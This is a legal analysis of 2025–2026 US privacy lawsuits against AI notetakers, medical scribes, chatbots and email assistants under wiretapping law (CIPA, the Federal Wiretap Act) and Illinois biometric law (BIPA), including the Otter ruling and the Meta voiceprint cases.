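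Even a visible bot gives limited notice, because it does not tell people what its maker will do with their words. Brewer says he had no reason to suspect that Otter, as opposed to the person using it, would keep the conversation. The callers to DISH and DirecTV made a similar argument after learning that an outside company had recorded them. If judges accept this argument for meetings, a bot's name on the screen may protect the person who wanted notes but not a vendor that uses the conversation for itself.

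### The Otter ruling

Four class actions filed against Otter in August and September 2025 became one case, *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, in the Northern District of California. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the combined complaint. The plaintiffs allege that Otter also took screenshots, made voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings, and trained its speech recognition on the recordings. Otter said in its privacy policy that it trained on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that might contain personal information, and that it would keep data for as long as its purposes required. Training was one of those purposes, so the plaintiffs argue that Otter could keep their conversations indefinitely.

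Otter asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing first that nobody had suffered an injury. Its lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs "do not plausibly allege that they disclosed private or sensitive information", as quoted in MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026). Judge Eumi Lee rejected the argument on 13 August 2026. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), she found that recording, transcribing and retaining private conversations without consent was a plausible injury.

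In *Thele v. Google*, which the same court decided five weeks earlier, the plaintiffs complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet without asking. They said that Gemini "could have" collected sensitive information, but did not identify any that it had actually used. The court held that this was insufficient for standing, according to Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies. The Otter case came out differently because the plaintiffs described recordings that Otter had made and kept.

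Otter's other main defence was that it only provided a service to the host or account holder, so it could not be a third party to the meeting. Judge Lee disagreed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including building machine-learning models, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Those allegations would satisfy both the extension test and the capability test from the telephone cases. The judge's reasoning leaves open whether a notetaker company that could train on meetings but never does would also count as an eavesdropper.

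*Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, by O'Connell, a consultant to wealth management firms, gives the fullest public account of the individual claims.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Goes ahead | Otter plausibly recorded for a tortious purpose, so one party's consent may not protect it |
| CIPA, main wiretapping claim | Goes ahead for every California plaintiff | Otter plausibly acted for itself as well as for the account holder |
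| BIPA | Goes ahead | Plaintiffs allege that Otter collected voiceprints without the required consent |
| Federal and California computer-access laws | Dismissed | Plaintiffs had not shown the kind of loss these laws require |
| Invasion of privacy | Goes ahead for one plaintiff only | That plaintiff described a call with a medical provider; others said only that their calls were "sensitive" |

The wiretapping and invasion of privacy claims had different results because they have different requirements. Section 631 protects even dull conversations, but a person suing for invasion of privacy has to show a reasonable expectation of privacy and an intrusion that an ordinary person would find highly offensive. That is difficult without revealing something about the conversation. The computer-access claims rest on laws against hacking. Brewer argued that people lost control over their personal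 data when Otter accessed their computers, but Judge Lee did not accept this as a loss. The judge let the plaintiffs amend most of the dismissed claims.

O'Connell also concludes from the order that laws requiring everyone's consent apply to Otter's customers. The judge is not deciding that, since Otter is the only defendant, and has not yet found that Otter itself broke any law. O'Connell's warning is still reasonable, because section 631 separately bans helping someone else wiretap.

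### When one person's consent is enough

Most states follow the federal rule of one-party consent, so a person there can run a notetaker in a meeting without telling anyone. Others, like California, require everyone's consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* therefore recommends telling all participants and getting their affirmative consent.

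That advice makes sense even for a host in a one-party state, because online meetings often cross state lines. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), staff at a brokerage in Georgia, a one-party state, recorded calls with clients in California. The California Supreme Court applied California's stricter rule but refused to award damages for past recordings. By the same reasoning, a host in Georgia who records a colleague in Los Angeles could break California law.

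Even where the law requires only one party's consent, someone in the meeting still has to give it. Barnes & Thornburg report that Otter, once connected to a user's calendar, joins every meeting on it, including those the user has declined. A user who is absent from a meeting is not a party to it and cannot consent for those who are there. Otter would then have to rely on the consent of the host, who may have let the bot in without knowing why it was there.

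Plaintiffs can also get around one-party consent through the Federal Wiretap Act's crime-tort exception, which covers recordings made to commit a crime or tort. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a case about a reporter's hidden camera, the Ninth Circuit held that the person recording must intend some further wrong, such as blackmail, even if the recording itself is unlawful.

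The account holder who switches on Otter usually just wants notes, so the plaintiffs point to Otter's purpose. Brewer argues that Otter took people's conversations to train its models for profit, and that this training violated computer-access laws and amounted to the torts of intrusion on private affairs and conversion (taking someone else's property and treating it as one's own). If he is right, Otter recorded for a tortious purpose, and the host's consent does not protect it.

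Companies reply that this argument is circular. Barnes & Thornburg point out that the torts alleged against Granola are "essentially the recording", while the Ninth Circuit requires a purpose beyond the recording. If every secret recording that violated a state privacy law also triggered the exception, Congress's choice of one-party consent would have little effect in states that require everyone's consent.

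The objection is strong against a claim of intrusion, because the intrusion happens when Otter listens. It is weaker against a claim about training, because training happens later and Otter could have skipped it. Conversion is therefore a better fit for the exception, but a judge would have to treat a person's conversation as property. The dismissal of the computer-access claims does not necessarily hurt the plaintiffs here, because the federal hacking law requires loss for a private lawsuit but not for some of its offences.

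Judges of the Northern District of California had disagreed about similar arguments before notetakers reached them:

- In *Brown v. Google* (2021), a judge let plaintiffs use the exception in a suit over private browsing in Google's Chrome. Google had allegedly added the intercepted data to profiles it already held, and that later use could itself be a tort.
- In a 2022 ruling on data that Meta collected from hospital websites, another judge noted that several colleagues had refused to apply the exception where the defendant mainly wanted to make money.

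Judge Lee's ruling is closer to the first approach, since she found it plausible that Otter had a tortious purpose. Otter would have a good defence under the second approach, because companies train AI models on customers' conversations to improve a product, not to harm the speakers. The first approach follows the statute more closely, because the statute refers to the purpose of committing a tortious act, and a person can commit a tort for profit.

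The dispute over the tortious-purpose exception mainly affects how many people the case can cover. Brewer's proposed California subclass covers people who were in California or in meetings hosted there. Only his federal claims cover the whole country, and the court has dismissed one of them, the computer-access claim, for now. If the exception also fails, people recorded entirely within one-party states could drop out of the wiretapping case, even if Otter trained on their words in the same way. If judges accept that training counts as a tortious purpose, a vendor that trains on meetings without asking could no longer rely on the host's consent anywhere in the United States.

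### Chamberlain v. Granola

Tarra Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, sued Granola in the same court on 30 July 2026, two weeks before Judge Lee's order. She alleges that Granola transcribed her online meetings through another participant's computer. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a class of people who never used the product as novel, though Brewer had proposed nearly the same class a year earlier.

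Her seven claims include ones under the Federal Wiretap Act and sections 631 and 632 of CIPA. According to PPC Land's account of her complaint, Granola trains AI models on its users' meetings by default on its free and business plans, and users have to find the setting and turn it off. Granola told users that it could not be sure of excluding data from before they opted out, or remove particular data from a trained model. Other participants in the meeting have no such setting because they have no account.

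Judge Lee's reasoning about Otter would help Chamberlain, because she also alleges that the vendor trained on the conversations. Granola trains on anonymised data, but that does not defeat a wiretapping claim. Brewer argued against Otter that a company has to learn what people said before it can remove the identifying details. Granola can also say that it does not save audio, which might give it an argument under section 632 but is little help under section 631, since its software transcribes the conversation live.

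The plaintiff's case against Granola is weaker on her federal claim, which depends on the crime-tort exception, and on her home state. Barnes & Thornburg note that without the federal claim, she would be a Florida resident relying mainly on California statutes, which would make a nationwide class much harder to certify. Granola had not responded on the merits by 12 August, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

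### Recording in the doctor's office

Some doctors use similar software, called an ambient AI scribe, to record visits and draft the notes. In July 2025 Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a clinic of Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group. He learned from his medical notes that the clinic had recorded it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. That November he filed a proposed class action in a California state court.

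Saucedo alleges that the software, made by a company called Abridge, sent everything said in the room, including symptoms and diagnoses, to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it. KPBS (2025) also reported an allegation that the software automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when nobody had asked them. Saucedo says the clinic apologised when he contacted it. Sharp told reporters it could not comment on pending litigation, and the court does not appear to have published a ruling on his claims.

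The allegation about the charts may turn out to be the most important one. A written record that the patient agreed would normally be a clinic's best evidence, but it isn't evidence of consent if the software inserts the same sentence whether or not the patient agreed. The allegation could also help patients sue as a class even if some consented and others didn't, because the same sentence in every chart raises a question common to all of them. The clinic could still answer that some doctors did ask for consent.

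Patients may struggle to check such a record against the recording. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports on a woman who asked The Vancouver Clinic, in Washington state, for the recording of her telehealth visit. She lost in court, under a state law that lets providers withhold information they keep solely for purposes such as quality assurance. A plaintiff in a lawsuit can demand such recordings as evidence if the clinic or vendor has kept them.

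In April 2026, patients brought a similar suit in federal court against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California health systems that used Abridge. TechTarget reports that they too rely on the state's requirement that everyone consent to being recorded. Section 632 covers conversations "in the presence of one another" as well as telephone calls. Confidentiality should be easier to establish in these cases than in the suits over business meetings, because few conversations are more obviously private than those during a medical examination.

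### Whose job is it to ask?

Otter tells account holders in its privacy policy to "make sure you have the necessary permissions" from other people. Granola says its customers "remain responsible for determining what notice or consent is required". This is reasonable because the person who switches on the notetaker knows who is in the meeting, can find out where they are and can ask them for permission. The vendor often does not know who or where they are, and the maker of a tape recorder does not have to contact everyone its customers record. A vendor that has told its customers to get permission might also argue that any recording without it was not wilful, and section 631 requires wilfulness.

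Otter tells its customers to get permission to record, but it controls the default settings. Brewer points out that a competitor, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording, whether or not they use the product. Otter could have built the same control, or turned on its advance notices for everyone. The instruction to get permission is also of little use if customers never see it, and the plaintiffs argue that Otter buried it in its policy. Most importantly, a customer's promise to the vendor does not replace the consent of the other people recorded. If the customer breaks that promise, the vendor may have a claim against the customer, but those people have still not agreed.

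The customer is not safe either. In the medical cases the patients have sued the health systems that used the software.

The vendor and the customer want different things from the conversation, so it makes sense to divide the duty to get consent between them. A host can fairly ask the others whether they mind a transcript, but is badly placed to ask whether the vendor may train its models on what they say, because the vendor alone decides how it uses the data and how long it keeps it. ZwillGen, whose lawyers defend companies, advises vendors that need outsiders' consent to obtain it themselves or build the product so that nobody can use it without that consent. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* recommends a contract that forbids training without explicit consent, which would also remove the fact Judge Lee relied on in treating Otter as a third party.

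## Can users sue a chatbot's maker for intercepting their own chats?

A person who types a question to ChatGPT is intentionally communicating with OpenAI, the company that makes it. That is a serious problem for a wiretapping claim, because someone who takes part in a conversation cannot be liable for wiretapping it. The telephone and meeting cases were different because the plaintiffs thought they were talking to a restaurant or a colleague while an outside company listened.

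Some users have sued anyway. Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* describes an earlier case in which users claimed that OpenAI broke the Federal Wiretap Act and CIPA by collecting what they typed into ChatGPT and into other companies' websites with ChatGPT built in. The claim about other companies' websites resembles the telephone cases, since a visitor to a shop's website is communicating with the shop, and OpenAI is the shop's vendor. The claim about ChatGPT itself involves no third party. Users could reply that ChatGPT is only a channel for text and that nobody at OpenAI took part in the chat, but a channel connects two people, and a ChatGPT user isn't using it to reach anyone else. The judge in *Ambriz v. Google* also held that a company acts through its technology. That reasoning hurt Google, whose software listened to other people's calls, but it helps OpenAI, because a company that answers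 through its chatbot is taking part in the chat.

Plaintiffs in the newer suits have therefore pointed to outsiders to the chat, namely Meta and Google, whose tracking code allegedly ran on ChatGPT's pages, and contractors who read users' chats. A suit against Google concerns an AI assistant inside email, where users write to other people, not to the chatbot's maker.

### Tracking code on ChatGPT's pages

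Saje Lim, a California resident, sued OpenAI on 5 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) called it one of the first federal cases about the disclosure of what people type to AI chatbots. Lim dropped it eight days later but kept the right to file again, according to a blogger who writes as p4sc4l. On the day Lim withdrew, Amargo Couture of San Diego filed a similar proposed class action in the Southern District of California. Her lawyers describe the alleged interception in Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026):

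1. OpenAI placed the Facebook Pixel, a piece of Meta's code, and Google Analytics on ChatGPT's website.
2. A user asks a question, such as "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?", and the question becomes the title of the browser tab.
3. While the browser is communicating with OpenAI, Meta's code makes it send a separate message to Meta that includes the topic of the chat.
4. If the user is logged in to Facebook in the same browser, that message carries a cookie (a small file that a website stores in the browser) containing her Facebook ID. Anyone with the ID can look up her profile and name.
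5. Google's code sends Google the query as well, with a cookie that identifies her Google account. When she signs up or logs in by email, it also sends a scrambled, or "hashed", copy of her address.
6. Meta and Google add what they receive to the data they use to target advertisements.

The allegation that Google can identify users is plausible, because a company that already has a person's address can scramble it in the same way and check whether the results match. But Couture's lawyers are wrong to say that Google can "decrypt" the scrambled address, since the scrambling method, hashing, can't simply be reversed.

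Tracking suits have a practical advantage over most other privacy cases about AI. Lawyers can see the messages being sent in a browser's developer tools, whereas only Google knows what Gemini did with an email. The lawyers seem to have adapted parts of the complaint from one about a healthcare website. It describes the invasion as serious because it involved "patients' private communications", although ChatGPT's users are not patients. This doesn't weaken the technical allegations.

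Users have brought similar claims over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, describes chatbots as the newest CIPA targets and looks to the August ruling against Otter for clues about how judges will treat them. That ruling helps plaintiffs only partly, because Otter allegedly listened to people who were talking to each other, while people talk directly to ChatGPT and Grok. To use it, a user has to argue that Meta or Google was the outside party listening in, as Otter allegedly was.

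### Is a prompt "contents"?

Couture claims under section 631 of CIPA that OpenAI helped Meta and Google eavesdrop, so she does not have to show that OpenAI itself eavesdropped. She must show that Meta and Google learned the contents or meaning of her messages in transit, without the consent of everyone involved, and that OpenAI helped them. Her claim under section 632 also requires a confidential communication and a recording or eavesdropping device.

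Federal law defines contents as "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A typed question clearly qualifies. Couture makes a slightly narrower allegation, that Meta received the topic of each chat and not the full exchange. The difference hardly matters if the tab's title repeats the question. A title such as "Knee pain advice" reveals less than the full prompt but still conveys some of the meaning. A message showing only that someone opened ChatGPT at noon would not be enough. p4sc4l similarly argues that the plaintiffs must prove that OpenAI shared prompts, or something meaningful derived from them, and not just generic analytics data.

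Couture should have less trouble showing that the interception happened in transit. In June 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against Express Scripts, an online pharmacy that used the Pixel. According to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026), she found it plausible that Meta had intercepted the customer's communications in transit. Couture describes the same mechanism, in which the browser sends Meta a copy while the user is communicating with the website.

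OpenAI may have a better argument about intent. Couture's own lawyers explain that Meta's tools automatically capture a page's address and metadata. If chat titles were sent to Meta only because of that default, OpenAI could say that it wanted to measure its advertising and never meant to share anyone's questions. That defence would be much weaker for any period after OpenAI learned what the code was sending.

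The federal claim is harder for Couture. One party's consent normally defeats it, and OpenAI consented by installing the code. She therefore relies on the crime-tort exception, as the plaintiffs did against Otter, and quotes *Brown v. Google*. But Google was the defendant in *Brown* and allegedly added the intercepted data to its own user profiles. Couture has sued only OpenAI, while Meta and Google allegedly build the profiles. She would have to show either that OpenAI shared their purpose or that sending private questions to advertisers was itself a tort that OpenAI meant to commit.

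Couture also needs standing, and federal judges in California have reached different results in 2026 when plaintiffs said that a website had shared what they did there:

- A visitor to the medical website Verywell Health said that it had told advertisers about his searches on genital warts and sexually transmitted infections. The court found no concrete injury, according to Inside Class Actions' *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (2026).
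- The Express Scripts customer, who also complained about health information, was able to go ahead.
- In October, a judge dismissed a suit by visitors to Crypto.com who said that the site had let outsiders track them after they rejected cookies. Law360's *Crypto.com Beats Website Users' Tracking Suit, For Now* reports that the judge did not think the information was sensitive enough.
- A suit over Meta's code on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles failed because the drivers had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*.

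The two health cases are hard to reconcile. Identity may explain part of the difference, since an Express Scripts customer signs in to a pharmacy account, while the Verywell visitor listed his searches, browsing history, IP address and device details. Couture's allegation about her Facebook ID would help her there. But in her original complaint she said only that she had typed queries about her health, finances and other private matters, without describing any of them. Her lawyers' only example of a question was about the Super Bowl. A judge who found the searches about genital warts insufficient would probably want much more than that.

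### Did users agree when they accepted the terms?

OpenAI first asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case in July 2026, arguing that Couture had consented by accepting the privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). Couture rewrote her complaint before the judge ruled, and OpenAI tried again on 19 August. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that its terms and policy warn users that it may share their prompts and other details of how they use ChatGPT with third parties. OpenAI also described the tracking tools as ordinary analytics and marketing technology, and pointed out that Couture uses Facebook and Google, which disclose their data practices in their own policies, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). Nobody appears to have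 reported a ruling on that motion by early December.

A privacy policy can count as consent only if users agreed to it. On 13 August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas, where xAI's terms require users to sue. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that the judge found Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. The ruling did not decide whether xAI wiretapped anyone, but a user who never agreed to the clause about Texas has probably not agreed to anything else in the same terms. The result depended on the layout of Grok's screens, so OpenAI could still do better than xAI.

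The agreement also has to cover the disclosure in dispute. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026), a post on an e-commerce news site, says that OpenAI's policies let it send prompts on any subject to vendors and service providers. Google is a service provider when it counts visitors for OpenAI, but Couture alleges that Meta and Google also used the information for their own advertising. Few people would expect that from the words "service providers". The judge in *Busby v. Invoca* reasoned similarly about callers who had heard only that DISH was recording them. A policy that named advertising companies as recipients of chat topics would be a much stronger defence.

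OpenAI's argument about the Facebook and Google policies also has weaknesses. Someone who accepts that Meta collects data from other websites has agreed in general terms, perhaps years before chatbots existed. Couture's proposed class covers everyone whose chats OpenAI disclosed, so it may include people who have no Facebook account and never accepted Meta's terms.

According to Shopifreaks, Couture's amended complaint quotes OpenAI's marketing, including a January report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day and a June report that 200 million people a month ask it about money. OpenAI replied that its policies make no exception for health or budgeting questions, which is a fair reading of a general clause. But consent depends on what a reasonable user would have understood, and a company that invites people to discuss their health will have a harder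 time arguing that they expected advertisers to learn about it.

Judges often leave disputes over consent for a later stage of the case. In June 2026, a federal judge in California let Chrome users pursue Wiretap Act and privacy claims because Google had not yet shown that they had agreed to the data collection, according to Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026). OpenAI could lose the consent argument on a motion to dismiss and still win it later with evidence of what users saw when they signed up.

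### Contractors who read the chats

On 14 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported on Project Lily, in which people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help OpenAI improve its models. Using leaked internal documents, Cox (2026) found in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that the prompts could include sensitive personal information. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), OpenAI uses hundreds of outside contractors for the work and says it anonymises the chats, but acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible.

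Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action two days after Cox's report. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

Wiretap law is a poor fit for this complaint. Under the Federal Wiretap Act, the Ninth Circuit requires interception to happen while a message is being sent, so a contractor who opens a saved chat later has not intercepted it. Section 631 is slightly broader because it also covers messages "being sent from, or received at" a place in California, but that wording still describes a message on its way. The contractors are less like the secret listener in *Ribas v. Clark* than like someone who later hears about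 a conversation from one of the parties, which here would be OpenAI.

Section 632 applies even to parties to a conversation, so a user could try to sue OpenAI for recording a confidential chat. But ChatGPT shows users their old chats, so they can hardly claim they didn't know OpenAI was keeping them. The contractors read the chats for OpenAI's benefit, so under the extension test they would count as part of OpenAI unless they used the chats for their own purposes.

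The claim that OpenAI misled people is more promising because it does not depend on when anyone read the messages. A court could find that OpenAI promised more privacy than it gave even if contractors read only saved chats. But the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a contractor read any of the plaintiffs' chats. If 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health alone, even millions of reviewed chats could be a small share of the total. Only OpenAI's records would show which chats were reviewed, and the plaintiffs cannot demand those records unless the case survives a motion to dismiss.

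### An assistant inside private email

An assistant in an email account is easier to treat as an outsider, because a Gmail user is writing to someone else and Google carries the message. The argument that protects OpenAI in its own chats therefore does not obviously protect Google when its Gemini software reads the mail.

Two Google users made this claim in *Thele v. Google* in November 2025, a month after Google allegedly turned Gemini on for everyone in Gmail, Chat and its video service Meet. According to Wen, the plaintiffs say users previously had to opt in. MLex's *Litigation over Gemini tracking users across services* reports that the plaintiffs sued under CIPA and California's computer-access law, as well as the state constitution and the federal Stored Communications Act. The Stored Communications Act protects saved messages from unauthorised access but exempts access that the service's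 provider authorises, which is an obvious problem for a suit against Google over Gmail.

That list does not include the Federal Wiretap Act, under which the plaintiffs would have faced the exception for communication providers that defeated Lisota's claim over RingCentral. Google could have argued that summarising a customer's mail is part of its email service, much as transcription was part of RingCentral's telephone service. Judges have rejected a similar defence when Google scanned email to target advertisements, but an assistant that helps the account holder is closer to the email service.

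Under section 631, the plaintiffs must show that Gemini learned the contents of a message in transit and that somebody in the conversation had not agreed. Their best example would be Meet, where software transcribes people as they speak. An email that has been in the inbox for a day is a much weaker example. Consent is also more complicated than with ChatGPT, because two people are involved and CIPA requires both to agree. Google's terms cannot bind a correspondent who uses another email service and has never accepted them.

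The court has not ruled on any of these points. Google argued in January 2026 that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it accessed their data or harmed them, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*. On 7 July, Judge Noel Wise agreed and dismissed the case for lack of standing, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Wen explains that the plaintiffs had not named any data that Gemini had accessed. The judge also refused to consider ordering Google to stop the practice, because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by "disabling the feature they say puts them at risk".

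Her point about the setting is sound for a user's own account. But if a friend leaves Gemini on, the software may still read what the plaintiff sends to that friend, and the plaintiff has no setting to prevent it. People recorded by notetakers are in much the same position.

Wen, whose law firm helped defeat an earlier suit against Microsoft and OpenAI over web scraping and users' prompts, sees a widely applicable principle that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. That is reasonable, but difficult when plaintiffs can't see what the software does. Gemini's output may sometimes provide the evidence. If Gemini displayed a summary of a message about someone's medical test, the recipient could describe both the message and the summary instead of alleging only that Gemini "could have" read it.

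The judge let the plaintiffs rewrite their complaint, and Bleicher and Landis reported in October that the plaintiffs had done so. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the new version by early December.

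## When does analysing a face or voice break biometric privacy law?

Unlike wiretapping laws, which protect what people say, BIPA protects measurements of their bodies, so a company can break it without learning what anyone said. The plaintiffs suing Otter bring both kinds of claim over the same meetings because they say its software measured their voices as well as transcribing them. Recordings and photographs are not themselves such measurements, so most of the disputes are about when software has turned a recording into a voiceprint or a photograph into a scan of face geometry.

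### The duties in section 15

Section 15 of BIPA places five duties on private companies, in this order:

1. A company that possesses biometric data must publish a written policy with a schedule for destroying them. It must do so once the data have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first.
2. Before it collects the data, the company must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing them, for what purpose and for how long. It must also receive a written release.
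3. The company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data, even if the person agrees.
4. It may disclose the data only with consent, to complete a financial transaction that the person requested, or where a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
5. It must store and transmit the data with the reasonable care expected in its industry, and protect them at least as well as its other confidential information.

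The second duty is stricter than the consent requirement in wiretapping law, because a caller who stays on the line after a recording announcement has not signed a release. Since 2024 an electronic signature has been enough, so a company can collect releases through a screen in an app. General permission to use someone's data may not satisfy BIPA, though. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge dismissed a California voiceprint suit against Meta because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data, while a separate BIPA case against the company continued. Under BIPA, Meta would have to show that the plaintiff had received the specific written notice described in section 15.

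Section 10 of BIPA (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*) limits the duties to a short list of identifiers, which includes voiceprints and scans of face geometry. It excludes photographs, writing samples, signatures, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour. It also excludes information that a health care provider captures from a patient, which would be a serious obstacle to an Illinois patient's BIPA claim over an AI scribe.

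The act separately covers "biometric information", meaning anything that a company derives from an identifier and uses to identify a person. A company therefore cannot avoid the law by converting a fingerprint into a code and deleting the original. But information derived from excluded items, such as photographs, does not count, so companies have argued that face scans made from photographs are exempt. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Illinois rejected that argument because the act lists scans of face geometry as identifiers and does not require them to be made in person. A company can keep photographs without a release, but it may need one before running face-recognition software on them.

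Voices are harder to classify because the act does not define a voiceprint. Nor does it expressly exclude sound recordings, as it does photographs.

### How software turns a face or voice into numbers

Facebook's Tag Suggestions, launched in 2010, proposed names for the people in a user's photographs. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) describes how it worked. The software looked for a face, cropped the picture around it, then centred the face, turned it to the front and adjusted its size. It then computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing the image, and compared it with "face templates", which Facebook stored only for its own users. To reduce processing, it checked only the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition. The software deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

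Voice software commonly works in a similar way. It cuts a recording into pieces a second or two long, and a neural network converts each piece into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, which engineers call an embedding. Developers train the network so that two pieces of speech from the same person give similar lists, whatever the words. To compare lists *a* and *b*, a program can compute their cosine similarity:

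(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the lists' overall size. A score near 1 suggests the same voice. The program treats the two pieces of audio as one speaker if their score is above a threshold the developer chooses.

A company can use this comparison to recognise a known person. It first stores a list of numbers under the customer's name, a step called enrolment, and then compares each new call with that list. The plaintiffs in *Turner v. Nuance* (Northern District of California) describe one such product, Gatekeeper, which creates a voiceprint of a caller so that a business can authenticate customers by voice.

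A transcription program may only need to detect when the speaker changes. It can compare the pieces of a single recording, group the similar ones and label the text "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", a process called diarization. The program needs no stored voices and may never identify the speakers, but the numbers it computes can closely resemble those in a voice authentication system. The lawsuits over meeting software are largely about whether computing such numbers is enough to break biometric privacy law.

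### Must the system identify the person?

The Ninth Circuit has held that a scan of face geometry is covered only if it can identify someone. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook but whose friends had uploaded photographs of him, had argued that a scan is covered simply because it is on the statutory list. The court reasoned that an identifier is "one that identifies" and that everything on the list is unique to a person. It also pointed to the fifth duty, which groups biometric data with other information that can "uniquely identify" someone.

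Companies have argued for a much narrower reading, under which a scan counts only if they use it to identify somebody. Apple made that argument in *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a case over its Photos app, and a federal judge in Illinois rejected it. The Ninth Circuit approved of that ruling, and later judges have repeated its summary that even if a company doesn't use face scans to identify a person, "BIPA applies if it could."

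Meta won because of evidence from a product manager, who stated that nobody could reconstruct a face from a face signature and that people without Facebook accounts were anonymous to the software. Zellmer answered that signatures could predict a person's age and gender, and that they recorded where the face was in the photograph. The court replied that gender only narrows the possibilities to about half the population, and the software had also matched Zellmer to a woman.

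The outcome depended more on what Facebook could compare the numbers with than on the numbers themselves. When a friend uploaded a picture of a user who had a stored template, Facebook could use the same sort of face signature to find the user's name, which was the purpose of the feature. It had no template for Zellmer. The same measurement could therefore be an identifier when held by a company such as Clearview, which has a vast collection of online faces, but not when held by a company with nothing to match it against.

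The trial judge agreed with Meta that it would be absurd to make Facebook get releases from strangers who happened to appear in photographs. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. It held that BIPA requires a release from strangers too if the company collects their biometric data, because section 15 protects "a person's or a customer's" data. A notetaker company therefore cannot escape BIPA merely by showing that it had no practical way to ask the other people in a meeting.

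The same test led to a different result in a case about voices. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, sued Meta over recordings she had made with their audio features. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Illston, who later decided Taylor's case against ConverseNow, let part of the complaint proceed. Delgado had cited Meta's patents on voiceprint technology and its privacy policy. According to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, the judge reasoned that a recording is more than just a recording if a company could use it to identify the speaker. She did not decide whether Meta had ever put the patents into practice.

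The Ninth Circuit had already decided *Zellmer* when Meta asked for summary judgment. Illston refused the request in May 2026 and unsealed her order the next month, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). Meta said that it had never used the recordings to identify Delgado, and Illston answered by quoting the line "BIPA applies if it could". Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* describes Delgado's evidence of systems that could link a recording to a user through account records and by estimating probable matches. Illston also held that a voiceprint does not require formal enrolment.

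*Delgado* is therefore consistent with *Zellmer*. The test in both cases was whether the company could identify the person, and Meta's evidence settled that question in *Zellmer* but not in *Delgado*. Illston took this view in July, when she refused Meta permission to appeal immediately because *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). Her *Delgado* ruling does not establish that Meta made voiceprints. A jury could find that Meta was able to identify the person or that it was not.

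Meta has a good objection to broadening the test. In a 2025 dispute over evidence, also in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it complained that Delgado was asking whether its technology could use recordings to "create" other data that could then identify someone. If that were enough, any company that stored speech and had access to ordinary voice-recognition software would possess voiceprints. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the face signature Facebook had already made could identify Zellmer, not whether Facebook could have made something better from his photographs. Delgado can reply that the act excludes photographs but not recordings, and that Meta already had the means to connect her recordings to her. Illston declined to say when a recording becomes a voiceprint, so companies that store recordings with customers' names cannot be sure whether they possess voiceprints.

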